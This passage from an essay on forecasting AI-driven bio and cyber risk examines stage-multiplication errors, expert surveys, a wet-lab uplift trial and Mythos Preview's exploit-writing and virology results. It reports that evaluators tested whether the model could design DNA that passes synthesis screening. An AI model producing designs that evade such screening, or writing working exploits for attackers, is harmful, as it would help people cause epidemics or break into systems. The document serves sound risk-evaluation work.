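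AI already increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single step. They describe a version of the method for other dangers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

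Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar model of the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could do the laboratory work, how many would be stopped anyway, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning.

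Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. But Righetti's own 90 percent range for the higher figure ran from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent, which is consistent with anything from almost no change to a disaster about every eight years.

### When one ability drives every stage

A forecaster who multiplies probabilities has to decide how the stages are connected. Suppose a harmful act has five stages, and AI has a 30 percent chance of getting someone through each one. If the stages are unrelated, the chance of getting through all five stages is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent.

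Now suppose that one underlying ability decides all five. If AI has it, each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time, and if AI lacks it, each succeeds 5 percent of the time. For each stage to keep its overall chance of 30 percent, the probability *q* that AI has the ability must satisfy

0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.3,

which gives *q* = 0.294. The chance that all five stages succeed is then

0.294 × 0.9^5 + 0.706 × 0.05^5 = 0.174,

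or about 17 percent, more than seventy times the first answer. A specialist asked about any one stage would correctly say 30 percent in both cases. Checking the specialists' answers one by one could therefore never reveal the error.

Asking the right conditional question does reveal it. The table shows the correct answers when one ability drives all the stages.

| Stage | Chance of success, asked on its own | Chance if all earlier stages succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
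|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 89% | 21% |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | 19% |
| 5 | 30% | 90% | 17% |

Success at the first stage is strong evidence that AI has the ability, so the estimate for the second rises from 30 to 80 percent. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the right overall probability, provided the experts can estimate them.

Murray and colleagues asked their experts for something close to this. Each estimate assumed success at the previous stage and a particular benchmark result. If an expert took "success at the previous stage" to mean that the attack had got that far, the answers would match the third column. An expert who considered only the previous stage would say 80 percent for each of the four later stages, giving an overall probability of 12 percent (0.3 × 0.8^4), which is too low but much closer than 0.24 percent.

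The benchmark result also helps as evidence about the underlying ability. With a perfect benchmark, the forecaster would know whether to use 90 percent or 5 percent for every stage, and the connection between stages would no longer matter. Real benchmarks are much less informative. Murray and colleagues had none for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access, and had to extrapolate from tests of other skills.

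When an attacker needs only one of several methods to work, a shared ability instead lowers the chance of success. Two unrelated methods with a 30 percent chance each give a 51 percent chance that at least one works. If both depend on the shared ability, they tend to fail together, and the chance is only 36 percent. Murray and colleagues' formula treats alternative methods as independent, so any connection that the benchmark doesn't capture would make that part of the estimate too high.

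The chance of completing every stage can't exceed the chance of completing the least likely one, however closely the stages are connected. Suppose the fifth stage depends on manual skill that AI doesn't affect, and people manage it 5 percent of the time. The chance of completing everything falls from 17 percent to about 1 percent, and even an AI that made the first four stages certain could raise it only to 5 percent. The general evidence for a shared factor comes mostly from written tests, so it provides little information about manual skill. In biology, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the work is done on paper and how much in a laboratory.

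### A virology test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

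The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that AI had reached it by April 2025.

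The forecasters had made the same kind of mistake as Hanson's respondents, but they were off by years instead of centuries. The mistake also affected the risk estimate, since anyone who accepted both median answers would have expected the fivefold increase in risk to begin in the 2030s. Taken literally, the same answers now imply a risk of 1.5 percent a year.

A later survey suggests that this reading is too simple. After o3 had passed the test, the institute asked 77 other specialists and superforecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3 percent. This survey's definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have raised the answer. The two groups may simply have disagreed. But someone who doesn't expect an AI to match top virologists until after 2030 probably imagines it with all the other abilities of a 2030s AI.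 o3 passed the test without many of those abilities, so it was less dangerous than the AI the experts had in mind.

### What happened in the laboratory

The second survey accompanied an experiment that measured practical uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI's help than with other resources. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the experiment for Active Site, a non-profit, in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that is not known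 to cause disease.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these figures with forecasts made before anyone knew the results.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | With AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
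| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted the beginners' success rates most accurately, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, although the order held in more than three quarters of the resampled data sets. The virologists were badly wrong about the success rates, but their two medians implied the smallest proportional benefit from AI, which was closest to the actual benefit.

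In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had done worse than experts on AI because they expected too little progress. In this trial they did better, again because they expected less than the others. A general habit of predicting small changes would explain both results, so the trial doesn't show that superforecasters understand AI in biology better than biologists do.

The trial is also weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that a trial with so few successes had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five of the trial's tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters' factor of 2.3 lies inside that range, so although they were clearly wrong about how many people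 would succeed, they may have been less wrong about how much AI helps.

The participants' progress through the tasks also suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69 percent of the AI group managed compared with 55 percent of the other group. But few people in either group completed the DNA work or produced enough virus, so the improvement in growing cells hardly affected how many finished everything.

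Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in a repeat in 2030.

### Why the test score came first

The virology test measures what a model knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports another model's results, describes the test as covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting but not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. In the Active Site trial, a beginner had to get the knowledge from the model and then act on it.

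Experts write the test questions in technical language, but Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In their study, the models often made mistakes with DNA sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because manual technique is easier to learn by watching.

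When Anthropic's experts tested Mythos Preview, several thought it helped most in the subjects they knew least about. One warned that people might only think so because they can't spot mistakes outside their own field.

Even people with doctorates in biology had trouble turning Mythos Preview's knowledge into a complete plan. The model scored 57 percent on the virology test, compared with an expert average of 22 percent. But when Anthropic asked trained biologists to write a full laboratory procedure with it, graders found an average of 4.3 of the 18 critical mistakes they checked for, each enough to make the whole procedure fail. Biologists using the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the newer model helped. Still, nobody produced a complete procedure, and carrying one out in a laboratory would have been harder still.

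The arithmetic of the ten-step problems described earlier applies here. A typical procedure has 4.3 mistakes in 18 critical points, so it gets 76 percent of them right. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76^18, or about 0.7 percent. Raising that chance to 50 percent would require 96 percent accuracy on each point. The points are surely connected, so these figures are not forecasts for real procedures.

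The same figures are also a reason not to expect the delay to last. If accuracy on each point rose from 76 to 96 percent, the chance of a flawless procedure would rise from less than 1 percent to about 50 percent. A forecaster who predicts slow growth from a low level because AI has just failed to help with a long task could be surprised, as the specialists who scored only complete answers were. If success in the laboratory rises in the same way, the forecasts for a repeat of the Active Site trial, which go from 7 percent in 2026 to 11 percent in 2030, would be wrong. They could be about right if manual skill is the main obstacle, since improving the written advice would prevent only some of the failures.

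### Hacking skills that came from general training

In cybersecurity, the practical ability to attack software arrived suddenly. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

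Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and attacking software. If that is right, a forecaster who followed only hacking research would have missed the cause, as Hanson's specialists did when general models overtook their own programs.

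Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training in security. The model learned from a large amount of public web text, which certainly includes writing about computer security, and training on difficult programming problems is close to training on security problems. The statement is good evidence that nobody had to build a special hacking program, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on no security material would have the same skills.

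The skills didn't all improve sharply at the same time either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen security tests, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. Those tests mostly measure exploit writing. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and companies had begun spending far more on the search. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

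A forecaster who separated the stages could therefore have seen in March 2026 that exploit writing was the bottleneck. It would have been harder to foresee that general training would largely remove that bottleneck within a month. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine separate steps into a complete attack.

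Government testers measure that ability directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks as well as separate exercises. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Interpreting such a result requires no multiplication, although a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

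Evidence from the Chinese company Moonshot complicates the idea that general ability explains everything. Its model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But it did much worse than the leading American models when British and American government testers examined its hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Someone who inferred Kimi K3's hacking skills from its general benchmark scores would have overestimated them.

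### Whether to keep the parts

The best reason to divide a forecast into stages is that it shows where a safeguard would work, which a single estimate of the overall risk can't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent as a baseline and 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their strongest models closed and protected them against misuse, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove almost 90 percent of the added risk.

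Splitting a forecast into stages also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who put the total risk at 0.1 percent and 1 percent may agree about laboratory skill and differ only about how many people would try. Experiments can help estimate laboratory skill, but they are much less help in estimating how many people would try.

Even so, a forecaster can't assume that progress at one stage leaves a safeguard at another unaffected, because the model that helps with the work may also help someone evade the checks. Anthropic tests for this, and found that Mythos Preview could produce DNA designs that worked or designs that passed the screening, but not designs that reliably did both. Testing the two abilities separately and multiplying the results would have overstated the danger. Multiplication can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and testing the whole task is the surest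 way to find out which.

Researchers have tried several repairs, but they have hardly begun to check whether any of them improves accuracy.

| Repair | Example | Checked against events? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded | Murray and colleagues | No |
| Assume that several abilities arrive together | Righetti | No, though reviewers gave similar medians |
| Estimate the risk if AI reaches a stated level | Forecasting Research Institute | Only the date of reaching the level, which was years too late |
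| Forecast the result of a whole task | Parry and colleagues | Yes: nearly twice too high without AI, five times too high with it |

Asking for a joint forecast is the only repair that has been checked against results, and it did badly. Forecasters of the Active Site trial were asked directly for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks, so they didn't have to multiply anything, but most of their estimates were still far too high. A joint forecast avoids a mistake in the arithmetic, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the forecasters lack. The more general experiments on splitting estimates suggest the same thing, since splitting helped only when people knew more about the parts than about the whole.

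It may never be possible to score the risk estimates. If the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic is 0.3 percent, one would occur about every 330 years on average, and at 1.5 percent, about every 67. Several years without one would be consistent with both estimates. Forecasters can test their methods only on the steps leading up to an epidemic, such as benchmark scores, simulated attacks and laboratory trials.

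For now it makes sense to use the stages to find bottlenecks and places for safeguards, and to base the overall probability on conditional estimates and tests of the whole task. A repeat of the Active Site trial would be a good chance to compare the methods. Its organisers could randomly assign forecasters to three groups. The first would predict how many participants will finish everything, the second how many will finish each task, and the third how many of those who finished the earlier tasks will finish the next one. The trial would need more participants or easier tasks than in 2025, because nine successes are too few to show which group came closest.
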